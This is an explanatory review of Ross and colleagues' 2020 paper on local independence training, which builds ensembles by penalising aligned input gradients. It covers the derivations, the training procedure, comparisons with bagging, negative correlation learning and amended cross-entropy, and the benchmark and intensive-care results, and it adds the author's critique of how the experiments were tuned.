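# Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models (Ross, Pan, Celi and Doshi-Velez, 2020)

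## Why ensemble members should differ away from the training data

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models for the same task, usually by averaging or voting. In *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, presented at AAAI 2020, Ross, Pan and colleagues proposed training the models together and penalizing any two whose outputs respond to the same small changes in the input. This method, local independence training (LIT), is meant to produce models that all fit the training data but extrapolate from it in different ways. The researchers tested it with small neural networks on tabular data.

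### How much disagreement is worth

Krogh and Vedelsby noted in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995) that a million identical networks hold no more information than one of them. They then worked out exactly how much disagreement among the networks reduces the ensemble's error.

Take an input whose true value is 1, and two models that predict 0.9 and 0.7. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, which average to 0.05. The ensemble predicts the mean, 0.8, and its squared error is 0.04. The missing 0.01 is the spread of the members: each prediction lies 0.1 from their mean, and 0.1 squared is 0.01. The same bookkeeping works at every input:

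ensemble squared error = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the ensemble's prediction

To see why, we can write each member's error as the ensemble's error plus the member's deviation from the ensemble. When we square this and average over the members, the cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero, leaving only the two squared terms. Krogh and Vedelsby also allow unequal weights, provided they are positive and sum to one. The derivation does not depend on how the members were trained.

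Now keep the two models exactly as good as before, but put them on opposite sides of the truth, at 0.9 and 1.3. The individual errors are still 0.01 and 0.09. The mean is now 1.1, so the ensemble's error falls from 0.04 to 0.01. (The identity is exact for squared error on real-valued outputs. For classifiers that vote it is more of a guide than a theorem.)

Extra spread among the members' predictions helps only if their own errors grow by less, and that condition is hard to meet on the training points. Once every member predicts the training labels correctly, the members agree there, so any spread that a method forces on them at those points is error. Krogh and Vedelsby noticed that if all the networks reach low error on the same examples, a point where they disagree strongly cannot be close to a training example. Useful disagreement therefore has to come from the regions between and beyond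 the training points.

Krogh and Vedelsby tried to make ensemble members differ by withholding different training examples from each. When they trained five networks on a square wave with 200 examples, withholding 40 from each gave about the same error on new inputs as withholding none. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes lowered the error and sometimes raised it.

### Two rules that fit the same data

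Disagreement far from the training data matters because new inputs often differ from old ones. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between training and use, while the relation of inputs to labels stays the same. For example, a hospital might train a model on the patients of one ward and use it on older patients. The older patients have different laboratory values, but a given set of values carries the same risk in both groups. Drift over time and selective data collection both cause such shifts.

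Suppose every training point has two features, x₁ and x₂, that always share a sign. The label is 1 when both are positive and 0 when both are negative. The data fill the upper right and lower left quadrants, and the other two quadrants are empty. The rules "predict 1 if x₁ is positive" and "predict 1 if x₂ is positive" both classify every training point correctly. But at the point (2, −3), the first rule predicts 1 and the second predicts 0. They disagree at every point in the empty quadrants because the signs of x₁ and x₂ differ there.

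More data of the same kind would not show which rule is right. The training loss is an average over training points, so two models with the same outputs at those points have the same loss, whatever their outputs elsewhere. A held-out test set from the same source leaves the same quadrants empty. Two models that match on all the training data may therefore agree in all, part or none of the empty quadrants, and we cannot tell which from their training predictions. Ross and colleagues built several two-dimensional datasets with similar gaps to illustrate this.

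The two rules can still be distinguished at the training points by their input gradients. A model's input gradient at a given input is the vector of rates at which its output changes as each input feature changes. If a model's score is x₁, its input gradient is (1, 0) everywhere; if the score is x₂, it is (0, 1). These vectors are perpendicular even where the two rules give the same classification. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) used the input gradient as a first-order description of a model's behaviour near an input, and noted that it is perpendicular to the decision boundary. Computing it requires no labels and no data from the empty quadrants.

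Ordinary training tends to find neither rule. In the master's thesis *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) trained networks on this dataset and found that they tended to learn a diagonal boundary, roughly "x₁ + x₂ is positive", whatever their random starting weights. An ensemble of such networks is close to Krogh and Vedelsby's example of a million copies of the same network.

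Suppose the x₁ rule is the true one, new points fall evenly over the empty quadrants, and every model outputs 0 or 1. A diagonal model gets half of these points wrong. Five diagonal models get the same half wrong, so their average error is 0.5, their spread is 0, and by the decomposition the ensemble's error is 0.5. The x₁ and x₂ rules also have an average error of 0.5, because the x₁ rule is right on all of these points and the x₂ rule is wrong on all of them. But at each point one rule predicts 1 and the other predicts 0, so an ensemble of the two has a mean prediction of 0.5 and a squared error of 0.25.

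The mixed ensemble improves on the diagonal models because it splits evenly where they give confident answers, half of them wrong. It still does not identify the true rule. The gain also depends on how the predictions are combined, because averaging the raw scores x₁ and x₂ and then taking the sign gives the diagonal boundary again.

### Underspecification

Ross and colleagues used the term "predictive ambiguity" and conjectured that small or selectively collected datasets have more of it. The term "underspecification" soon replaced it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first circulated in November 2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. Such models fit the data equally well but behave differently on other inputs,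 and the two-rule dataset is about the smallest example one can draw.

Large networks show it as well. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes fifty image classifiers of one standard design (ResNet-50) that differed only in their random training seed. Their accuracy was practically equal on the usual test photographs, but varied by orders of magnitude more on some sets of corrupted photographs, such as blurred or pixelated ones. This complicates the picture from the small example a little, because a change of seed alone can produce models that extrapolate differently, at least in image networks of that size. However, changing the seed gives no control over how the models differ.

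More recent work studies the Rashomon set, the collection of all models whose performance is within a small tolerance of the best. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the set's diversity as both a resource and a risk. An institution can switch to a different, equally accurate model when someone attacks the one in use, but releasing more of these models leaks more about the training data. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) is more critical of the disagreement between models, because one may refuse a loan that another, equally accurate, would grant.

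Hsu and colleagues also prove that near-optimal models remain near-optimal under a small covariate shift, but the shift must be very small, so the theorem doesn't remove the worry about empty quadrants. In the two-rule example, with a tolerance of 0.02 in the loss, it applies only if no more than about one new point in 20,000 falls in an empty quadrant.

### From explanations to ensembles

LIT began as a tool for explaining models. The 2017 paper by Ross and colleagues addressed networks that are right for the wrong reasons, and one of its proposals was a procedure called "find-another-explanation". The procedure trains a network normally and marks, for each training example, the features with the largest input gradients (often those with at least 0.67 of the largest component's magnitude). It then trains a second network with a penalty on input gradients at the marked features, marks the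 features with the largest gradients in that network too, and repeats until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. A domain expert can choose the most sensible of the resulting models.

This worked well on suitable data. In one test, the class of each tiny colour image could be determined by either of two rules: whether the four corner pixels had the same colour, or whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. The first network always learned the corner rule. The second learned the top-row rule, and the third, which was penalised for using either rule, had low accuracy. In another test, each handwritten digit had a grey patch in one corner whose shade indicated the digit during training but was random at test time. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. One further round of the procedure raised test accuracy to that of a network trained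 on clean digits, although by the last round some models had started to use the patch again.

The procedure fails on the two-rule dataset after the first network. That network learns the diagonal boundary, so both features have large gradients everywhere. The marks then cover every feature, leaving nothing different for a second network to use. In the thesis, Ross instead trained two networks at the same time, with a penalty that is smallest when their input gradients are orthogonal. One network learned a horizontal boundary and the other a vertical one.

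The workshop paper *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2018) turned this into a general method, still with the aim of interpretability. It argued that when several simple rules fit the data, standard training returns a blend of them that is harder to understand than any single rule, and that an expert would do better choosing among the separate rules.

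The paper defines what a complete list of such rules would be. Two models are locally independent if their input gradients are orthogonal at every input. A *maximal set* is a set of classifiers that all fit the training data to within a small tolerance and are pairwise locally independent, with no further accurate classifier independent of them all. The set must also be as large as possible. Without this last condition, the diagonal model alone would qualify in the two-rule example, because a model independent of it could depend only on x₁ − x₂, which does not separate the classes. The pair made of the x₁ rule and the x₂ rule is larger, and it is the only pair of perpendicular straight boundaries that both fit the data. If one boundary tilts away from its axis while still fitting the data, the other must cut through the data.

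A maximal set cannot have more members than the input has features, since a space of D dimensions has at most D mutually orthogonal directions. The researchers assumed they knew the right number within that limit. When they trained too many models, some had low training accuracy, which is at least a sign to stop adding models.

The paper's larger test with known rules had eight features and four rules, each a function of its own pair of features. The researchers kept only training points on which all four rules gave the same label, so any one rule was enough to fit the data. They then scored each model on four test sets, one per rule, without that restriction. Logistic regression, which many people consider interpretable, reached 0.99 accuracy in training but 0.70, 0.75, 0.61 and 0.49 on the separate rules. It had blended the rules, and its accuracy on the last one was no better than chance.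 A decision tree, a random forest and a support vector machine all scored 1.00 in training and between 0.47 and 0.77 on the separate rules. A normally trained neural network also blended the rules. Four jointly trained networks each came very close to one of the four rules.

This is good evidence that orthogonal gradients can separate rules that ordinary training mixes. But the conditions were about as favorable as possible, because the researchers had planted the rules, every rule fitted the labels perfectly, and the method was given the correct number of models in advance. The researchers also didn't test whether people find the separated models easier to understand, leaving user studies to later work.

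The 2020 paper changed the goal from interpretability, the focus of the earlier workshop paper, to predictive accuracy. Ross and colleagues observed that most methods for diverse ensembles, including negative correlation learning, define diversity by differences in training-set predictions, which gives the members no incentive to differ where there is no data. They hypothesised that models that extrapolate differently would predict better under covariate shift, and that the only trade-off between diversity and accuracy would be the one imposed by the dataset. This goal is harder to meet than the workshop paper's because averaging keeps a wrong rule that an expert who saw both rules could discard. The ensemble therefore gains only where the added diversity outweighs any accuracy its members lose by no longer blending the rules.

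## How the local independence penalty works

To train locally independent models, Ross and colleagues penalize the squared cosine of the angle between the models' input gradients. They chose this quantity because it is large when two models respond to the same features, is small when they respond to different ones, and takes little compute to differentiate. We can derive it from geometry or from statistics.

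### Moving along one model's gradient

Let f and g be the scores of two models. If f relies on different features from g near a training input x, a small step from x in the direction that raises g fastest should leave f unchanged. For example, if f = x₁ and g = x₂, the step increases x₂ but doesn't change x₁, so f stays the same.

The 2020 paper turns this into an error measure. Let x_g be the point in a small neighbourhood of x where g is highest. Then

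IndepErr(f, g) = E[(f(x_g) − f(x))²]

where E is the average over the data. The square makes a rise in f count the same as a fall.

Computing this exactly is awkward because finding x_g is an optimisation problem of its own. A program would have to search around every training input for the highest value of g, and repeat the search after every update because g keeps changing. A first-order approximation avoids the search. In a very small neighbourhood g is almost linear, so its highest point lies along its gradient, at about x + ε∇g(x) for some small ε. Since f is almost linear there too, its change is the dot product of its own gradient with that step:

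f(x_g) − f(x) ≈ ε ∇f(x)·∇g(x)

Suppose ∇f is (2, 1), ∇g is (1, 2) and ε is 0.01. The step ε∇g is (0.01, 0.02), and f changes by 2 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.04. If ∇g is (−1, 2) instead, the step is (−0.01, 0.02), and f changes by 2 × (−0.01) + 1 × 0.02 = 0.

The dot product depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them. If we halve both scores everywhere, every classification stays the same but the dot product falls to a quarter. Networks could therefore lower such a penalty by becoming less sensitive to their inputs, without becoming any more different. Dividing by the lengths removes this option and leaves the squared cosine penalty, which the paper calls CosIndepErr:

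CosIndepErr(f, g) = E[cos²(∇f, ∇g)] = E[(∇f·∇g)² / (‖∇f‖² ‖∇g‖²)]

The squared cosine is 4² / (5 × 5) = 0.64 for (2, 1) and (1, 2), and 0 for (2, 1) and (−1, 2).

In the thesis, Ross squared the cosine so that the penalty would never be negative, would be smallest for orthogonal gradients, and would stay small for nearly orthogonal ones. Without the square, gradients pointing in opposite directions would receive the lowest penalty. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) wanted opposite gradients in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, because they were defending ensembles against inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. Ideally, an alteration that raises one model's loss would lower another's. LIT penalizes opposite gradients as much as identical ones, because a model whose prediction falls whenever another's rises is responding to the same features.

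The practical benefit of dividing by the lengths is less clear. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) compared the squared cosine with a dot-product penalty on images made of four small pictures, any one of which was enough to determine the training label. They tested reliance on each picture separately and averaged the accuracy of the best model for each. The average was 79.2% with 128 models trained with the dot-product penalty, but only 71.9% with 1,024 models trained with the cosine penalty. The dot product also worked better on features from a pretrained network, and they did not know why.

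### The same penalty from random noise

In the 2018 workshop paper, Ross and colleagues defined two models as locally independent at x if small random changes to x produce statistically independent changes in their outputs. Let ε now be a random vector with one entry per feature, each drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². When σ is small, adding ε to x changes the two outputs by about ∇f·ε and ∇g·ε.

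Both changes are weighted sums of the same Gaussian draws, so they are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their covariance is

E[(∇f·ε)(∇g·ε)] = ∇fᵀ E[εεᵀ] ∇g = σ² ∇f·∇g

The last step uses E[εεᵀ] = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. This holds because each component of ε has variance σ² and different components are uncorrelated. In the same way, the variances are σ²‖∇f‖² and σ²‖∇g‖². When we divide the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, σ² cancels and the correlation is cos(∇f, ∇g).

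Jointly Gaussian variables are independent exactly when their correlation is zero, so orthogonal gradients mean independent responses. For other angles, the mutual information between the two changes (how much knowing one tells us about the other) is

−½ ln(1 − cos²(∇f, ∇g))

For (2, 1) and (1, 2), the mutual information is −½ ln 0.36, or about 0.51 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). For (2, 1) and (−1, 2) it is 0. When the gradients are nearly orthogonal, the mutual information is close to half the squared cosine, so lowering one lowers the other proportionally. As the gradients align, the mutual information goes to infinity, while the squared cosine only rises to 1. The squared cosine is therefore safer to optimise, since networks trained on the two-rule dataset tend to start out aligned.

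Local independence is between the models' responses to small random changes in an input, not between their predictions. The x₁ and x₂ rules classify every training point alike, so on the training set each rule's prediction determines the other's. But if we nudge any one of those points at random, the change in x₁ is independent of the change in x₂. The penalty can therefore be zero even when every model fits every training label.

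The derivation holds only in a tiny neighbourhood of each input. LIT applies the penalty only at training inputs, so it doesn't force the gradients to stay orthogonal in the quadrants without training data, where the models are supposed to differ. The method relies on the networks being smooth enough that their gradients change little for some distance beyond the data.

### The full loss

In the two-rule example, two copies of the diagonal model x₁ + x₂ both have gradient (1, 1), so their penalty is 1. Replacing one copy with the x₁ rule gives gradients (1, 1) and (1, 0) and a penalty of 0.5. Pairing the x₁ rule with the x₂ rule gives a penalty of 0.

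For M models, the 2020 loss adds these penalties to the usual prediction losses:

L = Σₘ E[−ln pₘ(y | x)] + λ Σₗ≠ₘ CosIndepErr(fₗ, fₘ)

Here pₘ(y | x) is the probability that model m gives to the correct label, and λ is the penalty strength. Each model has to predict the labels on its own, because the first sum scores each model separately rather than scoring their average. The university textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) presents the squared cosine as a differentiable way to impose orthogonality.

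Suppose two diagonal models each have a prediction loss of 0.05, while the separate rules have 0.08 each because they are a little harder to learn. The total loss is 0.10 + 2λ for the diagonal pair and 0.16 for the separate pair, so the separate pair has the lower total once λ exceeds 0.03.

The 2 appears in front of λ because the 2020 sum runs over ordered pairs, so it counts models 1 and 2 twice, as (1, 2) and as (2, 1). The 2018 loss counts each pair once. A λ of 0.1 in the 2020 formula therefore has the same effect as a λ of 0.2 in the 2018 formula.

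The code that Ross and colleagues released with the 2020 paper follows neither formula exactly. It counts each pair once, but it sums the penalty over a batch of training inputs while averaging the prediction loss. With the default batch size of 256, a λ in the code is equivalent to one 128 times as large in the printed formula, so the default of 0.01 corresponds to 1.28. If the whole training set has fewer than 256 examples, the batch is smaller and the same λ gives a weaker penalty. Reusing a published value of λ therefore requires knowing which convention it follows.

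The penalty's relative weight also depends on the number of models, M. Each model has one prediction loss but belongs to M − 1 pairs, so if λ stays the same, going from two models to thirteen multiplies the penalty's weight on each model by twelve. Teney and colleagues divide the prediction loss by M and the penalty by M², which keeps the relative weight of the two terms within a factor of two as M changes.

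Choosing λ by accuracy on held-out data from the same source is risky, because that data can contain the same misleading patterns as the training set. For the earlier penalty on marked features, Ross suggested raising the strength until the penalty and the prediction loss were about equal in size, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. This may not carry over to LIT, because its penalty should fall to zero when training succeeds.

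### One training step

For a problem with two classes, the released code trains the models like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled inputs and run it through every network. Each network produces a log-odds score for each input, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of the positive class.
2. Compute each network's average prediction loss from the scores and the labels, and add up the losses. (The code also adds a small penalty on large weights.)
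3. Differentiate each log-odds score with respect to the input features. This gives one input gradient per network per input.
4. For every pair of networks and every input, compute the squared cosine of the two gradients, with 10⁻⁶ added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Add these up and multiply by λ.
5. Add the results of steps 2 and 4, differentiate the total with respect to the weights of all the networks, and update all of them together.

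The networks must start with different random weights. If two networks started with the same weights and trained on the same batches, the symmetry of the loss would give them identical updates, and the penalty could never make them differ.

Only step 2 uses labels. The slope of the log-odds score depends only on the network and the input, so one could also compute the penalty at unlabelled inputs. With more than two classes, the code defaults to the gradient of the prediction loss, which requires labels, but also includes a label-free alternative.

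Ross and colleagues used gradients of the log-odds rather than of the probability p to avoid underflow. The two gradients point in the same direction, but the probability gradient is the log-odds gradient multiplied by p(1 − p), which becomes tiny when a network is confident. For example, suppose two identical networks have log-odds of 5 (a probability of about 0.993) and log-odds gradients of length 1. The squared cosine of these gradients is 1. Computed from the probability gradients, with 10⁻⁶ added to the denominator, it is about 0.002, so the penalty almost vanishes.

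### How many models can be independent

As with maximal sets, the number of locally independent models cannot exceed the number of input features. Beyond that limit, some penalty is unavoidable. With three models and two features, the best arrangement puts the gradients along lines 60 degrees apart, so each pair has a squared cosine of 0.25. Training still runs, because λ only weighs the penalty against the prediction loss, but the models overlap or lose accuracy.

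When the inputs have many features, a low penalty is weak evidence that the models use meaningfully different ones, because even two random directions in D dimensions have an average squared cosine of only 1/D. This average is 0.5 for two features and 0.001 for a thousand.

Teney and colleagues argue that the relevant limit is the dimension of the data manifold, the lower-dimensional part of input space where real data lie. Their composite images had 256 pixels, but they estimated the manifold's dimension at about 24. When they trained the models with an extra constraint that kept the gradients close to the manifold, accuracy fell with more than 24 models.

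The labels can lower the number further. Suppose the training data filled all four quadrants and the label depended only on the sign of x₁. Every accurate model would then have nearly the same boundary, and the models' input gradients would align there because they are perpendicular to it. A second model could become independent near the boundary only by misclassifying some points. Teney and colleagues trained more models than a dataset supported and noticed that the prediction loss stayed high for some models and converged normally for the rest. They suggested counting the models that converge as a measure of underspecification, but left testing this to later work.

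Away from the boundary, however, two models can have a low penalty and still classify everything alike. Consider f = x₁ and g = x₁ exp(x₂). Since exp(x₂) is always positive, both scores have the same sign everywhere, but the squared cosine of their gradients is 1 / (1 + x₁²), which is only 0.1 at x₁ = 3. The models differ there in how their confidence varies, which lowers the penalty. Whether models with a low penalty actually disagree therefore has to be checked on new data.

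### Computing cost and activation functions

Step 5 takes more computation than ordinary training because it differentiates a quantity that already contains derivatives. Ross and colleagues put the training time at about 1.5 times that of random restarts, an ensemble whose members differ only in their random starting weights. LIT also needs all its networks in memory at once, whereas random restarts can be trained one after another. Teney and colleagues report that memory grows in proportion to the number of models, while computing time grows more slowly if the networks run in parallel. For linear classifiers, the input gradient is the weight vector, so training needs no second derivatives and the extra computation disappears.

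The activation function, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies, affects how well the penalty trains. In a network with one hidden layer, the input gradient is a sum over hidden units, and each unit's contribution is proportional to the slope of its activation function at that input. Sigmoid and tanh functions flatten at both ends, so a unit pushed far enough in either direction contributes almost nothing. The optimiser can change the direction of the gradient just by pushing units into the flat parts. This may be why LIT behaved inconsistently with sigmoid and tanh units in the 2020 paper.

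The released code uses ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that ReLU units made many entries of the loss gradients in their networks exactly zero, so many of the products in the cosine were also zero and passed no training signal back. They switched to Leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative values and which Teney and colleagues also used. The problem is probably milder in the small tabular networks of the 2020 paper, because every feature feeds into all 256 hidden units and some of these are nearly always active.

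### Feature scaling

Whether two gradients are orthogonal depends on the units of the features. For example, suppose two models have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. If the second feature is recorded in units a tenth as large, its values become ten times as big, and a change of one unit has a tenth of the effect. The models still make the same predictions, but their gradients become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The squared cosine rises from 0, which counts as independent, to (0.99 / 1.01)², or about 0.96, which is almost fully aligned.

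The penalty depends on the units of the features. Its derivation adds noise of the same numerical size to every feature, so changing a feature's units changes the real amount that the noise represents. The x₁ and x₂ rules are unaffected because their gradients point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), which stay perpendicular when an axis is stretched. For models that combine features, stretching an axis can change the angle between the gradients.

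Ross and colleagues standardised their benchmark datasets, giving each feature a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the noise is the same fraction of each feature's original standard deviation. This is a reasonable default, but it is still a choice about which input changes count as equally large.

The features also have to stay fixed during training. Teney and colleagues applied the penalty to the outputs of a pretrained network and warned against training that network further with the same penalty. The network could learn to copy one feature into several output channels. Models that each use a different copy would then have orthogonal gradients while relying on the same information.

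## How it compared with bagging, negative correlation learning and other methods

Ross and colleagues compared LIT with random restarts, bagging, AdaBoost, negative correlation learning (NCL) and amended cross-entropy. The last two are the most similar to LIT because they also train the models jointly to differ from each other, but they diversify the models' predictions rather than their input gradients.

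### How the rival methods create diversity

Random restarts get all their diversity from different starting weights. Bagging trains each model on its own random sample, drawn with replacement from the training examples. If each sample is as large as the original set, it leaves out about 37% of the examples, and the omitted examples differ from model to model.

AdaBoost trains models one after another and gives more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. When a network fits every training example, AdaBoost has no mistakes to reweight. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that when earlier models make few or no mistakes, training later models on those mistakes is likely to produce further spurious correlations.

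Liu and Yao described NCL in *Simultaneous training of negatively correlated neural networks in an ensemble* (1999). It was designed for regression. If model i predicts fᵢ, the target is t and the ensemble's mean prediction is f̄, the model's loss is

eᵢ = ½(fᵢ − t)² + λ(fᵢ − f̄) Σⱼ≠ᵢ (fⱼ − f̄)

Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the sum on the right equals −(fᵢ − f̄) and the penalty is −λ(fᵢ − f̄)². The penalty therefore lowers the loss as a model's prediction moves away from the ensemble's mean.

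Liu and Yao treated f̄ as fixed when they differentiated the penalty, which gives the gradient

(fᵢ − t) − λ(fᵢ − f̄)

Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, pointed out that f̄ isn't really fixed, but showed that correcting this only rescales λ, and leaves it unchanged when there are two models. They also explained that at λ = 0 each model trains independently, while at λ = 1 the gradient is f̄ − t for every model, so the ensemble trains as if it were one large model.

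For example, suppose the target is 1 and two models predict 0.9 and 0.7. At λ = 0 their gradients are −0.1 and −0.3, so training raises the lower prediction faster and the gap narrows. At λ = 1 both gradients are −0.2 and the gap stays the same. At λ = 1.5 the gradients are −0.25 and −0.15, so the gap widens.

Amended cross-entropy (ACE) is a version of this idea for classifiers. Shoham and Permuter (2020), in *Amended Cross Entropy Cost*, give the loss of model k in an ensemble of K models as

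H(p, qₖ) − γ/(K − 1) Σⱼ≠ₖ H(qⱼ, qₖ)

Here p is the true label distribution, qₖ is the model's predicted distribution and H is the cross-entropy, which is large when the second distribution gives low probability to outcomes that are likely under the first. The loss trains each model to match the labels while differing from the other models. But if the other models predict the label with near certainty, H(qⱼ, qₖ) is almost the same as H(p, qₖ), so the diversity term only scales the ordinary loss down to about (1 − γ)H(p, qₖ).

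### Why NCL trades accuracy for diversity

Negative correlation learning (NCL) rewards models for disagreeing at the training points, but models that are accurate there can disagree only by becoming less accurate. For regression, Brown and colleagues traced this conflict to a term shared by the members' average error and the spread of their predictions, so increasing the spread also affects the error.

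LIT avoids this conflict unless the data leave too little room for different boundaries, because orthogonal gradients don't require different predictions.

On the two-dimensional datasets, random restarts learned almost identical boundaries. LIT rotated the boundaries across the gaps in the data even at very low λ, and at higher λ it made them fully orthogonal, with a slight loss of accuracy on one dataset.

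NCL's two models learned identical boundaries at low λ, and at λ = 2 and above one of them did no better than random guessing. Ross and colleagues therefore searched between 1 and 2 for the highest λ at which both models still classified at least 90% of the training points correctly. The resulting boundaries had shifted sideways into the training data but hadn't changed outside it. The ensembles still classified the training data perfectly but gained no diversity in the gaps in the data.

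A little arithmetic explains this narrow range. Suppose the label is 1, outputs must lie between 0 and 1, and one of two models already predicts 1. If the other predicts f, its NCL gradient is (f − 1)(1 − λ/2), so training raises f towards the correct label when λ is below 2 and lowers it towards 0 when λ is above 2. When λ is below 1, as in the example above, any gap between the two models shrinks. This assumes each prediction can move on its own, which is only roughly true of a network, but it matches what happened.

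### The benchmark tests

The benchmark networks had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units. Ross and colleagues trained them on five public datasets with two classes each: mushroom (edible or poisonous), ionosphere (radar returns), sonar (metal or rock), SPECTF (heart scans) and electricity (price movements).

Ross et al. split each dataset in two ways. The random split used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, with a fifth of the training data set aside for validation. For the extrapolation split, meant to test the models under covariate shift, they standardised the features, trained on the half of the data nearest the origin, and used the outer half for validation and testing.

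The researchers chose the number of models for each method from 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13. For LIT, NCL and ACE, they also chose λ from 16 values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁴ to 10. They based these choices on validation AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and ran everything ten times. The table gives the mean test AUC.

| Split and dataset | Restarts | Bagging | AdaBoost | NCL | ACE | LIT |
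|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random: mushroom | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random: ionosphere | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Random: sonar | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Random: SPECTF | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Random: electricity | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Extrapolation: mushroom | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
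| Extrapolation: ionosphere | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Extrapolation: sonar | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Extrapolation: SPECTF | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Extrapolation: electricity | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

On random splits, LIT's gains were small. The largest was on ionosphere, where it scored 0.98 against 0.96 for the best rivals. On extrapolation splits, it led clearly on ionosphere (0.96 against 0.90) and by less on mushroom (0.96 against 0.94), with little or no difference on the other three datasets. For sonar and SPECTF, most scores varied between runs by about 0.03 to 0.06, so a difference of 0.01 means little.

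LIT made the models' errors less correlated, but that evidently isn't enough by itself to improve AUC. On the ionosphere extrapolation split, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.2 for LIT and about 1 for restarts. ACE reached 0.3 on the same split, but its AUC was still only 0.90. On sonar, LIT halved the error correlation without any gain in AUC over restarts.

I think the extrapolation results are weaker evidence about covariate shift than they look. Ross and colleagues chose λ and the ensemble size using validation data from the outer half, so they tuned the methods on shifted data. Someone deploying a model usually has no labelled data from the new distribution. They also chose from 80 combinations of settings for LIT, but only five for restarts. The comparison with NCL and ACE is fairer because each also had 80 combinations, although NCL needed a finer search. Neighbouring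 values of λ differed by a factor of about 2.15, so only one of the 16, λ = 1, fell in the range from 1 to 2 where two-model NCL had worked.

The paper also tests only one kind of shift, from points near the origin to points farther out. A new hospital or measuring device might change the inputs differently. The shift didn't always lower scores, since restarts scored higher on SPECTF's extrapolation split than on its random split. Ionosphere, sonar and SPECTF have only a few hundred examples each, and the ten reruns of an extrapolation split all train on the same inner half. The spread across reruns is therefore a poor guide to how the results would vary with new data.

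### Predicting deaths in intensive care

The largest test used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The task was to use laboratory results, vital signs and basic demographics to predict whether a patient would die in hospital.

Ross and colleagues describe the dataset as 1,053,490 "patient visits", but this can't be right, because the MIMIC-III database covers only 38,597 adult patients, 49,785 hospital admissions and 53,423 intensive-care stays (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). The million cases are probably repeated records of the same patients. Ross and colleagues followed the patient selection in *Predicting intervention onset in the ICU with switching state space models* (Ghassemi, Wu and colleagues, 2017), which included 36,050 patients. If the selections match, there are about 29 records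 per patient.

This matters for the results as well as the wording, because records from one patient resemble each other. If a patient's records were split between the training and test sets, the test would be easier than predicting for new patients. Ross and colleagues don't report whether they kept each patient's records in the same set.

They trained each method on the full dataset and on only 1,000 cases:

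| Training data | Restarts | Bagging | AdaBoost | NCL | ACE | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 0.750 | 0.751 | 0.752 | 0.753 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 1,000 cases | 0.684 | 0.690 | 0.678 | 0.697 | 0.684 | 0.711 |

With the full dataset, LIT had no advantage, and tuning most often chose the weakest penalty in the grid, λ = 10⁻⁴. The grid didn't include zero, so we don't know whether a weaker penalty would have done better. With 1,000 cases, LIT was the best method. It beat restarts by 0.027, about two fifths of what restarts gained from having the full dataset instead of 1,000 cases.

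This result fits the conjecture that small datasets leave more room for different models to fit equally well. It is evidence about scarce data rather than covariate shift, since the researchers didn't deliberately shift the test data. It also avoids the main problem with the extrapolation splits, because tuning didn't use shifted data.

The gain came from combining the models. In two-model ensembles trained on the 1,000 cases, each LIT model became less accurate as λ rose, while the correlation between their errors fell towards zero. So LIT gradually trades individual accuracy for diversity on real data. NCL and ACE behaved like restarts over a wide range of low λ and became usefully diverse only in a narrow range around or just below λ = 1. At higher λ, they collapsed into one model that always predicted 0 and another that always predicted 1.

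### Choosing the penalty strength and ensemble size

LIT gave useful diversity over several orders of magnitude of λ, but the best λ depended on the number of models. On the 1,000 intensive-care cases, two models at λ = 1 did about as well as thirteen at λ = 10^−2.33, or roughly 0.005. Between these sizes, the best λ fell as the ensemble grew, roughly in a straight line on logarithmic axes.

The penalty's weight on each model rose twelvefold, which explains only part of the fall in the best λ by a factor of about 200. The rest may be because thirteen independent models that all predict well are hard to find, so a large ensemble works better with partial independence. Ross and colleagues suggested that the relation between the best λ and the ensemble size could measure a dataset's ambiguity, but they didn't test this on datasets of known ambiguity.

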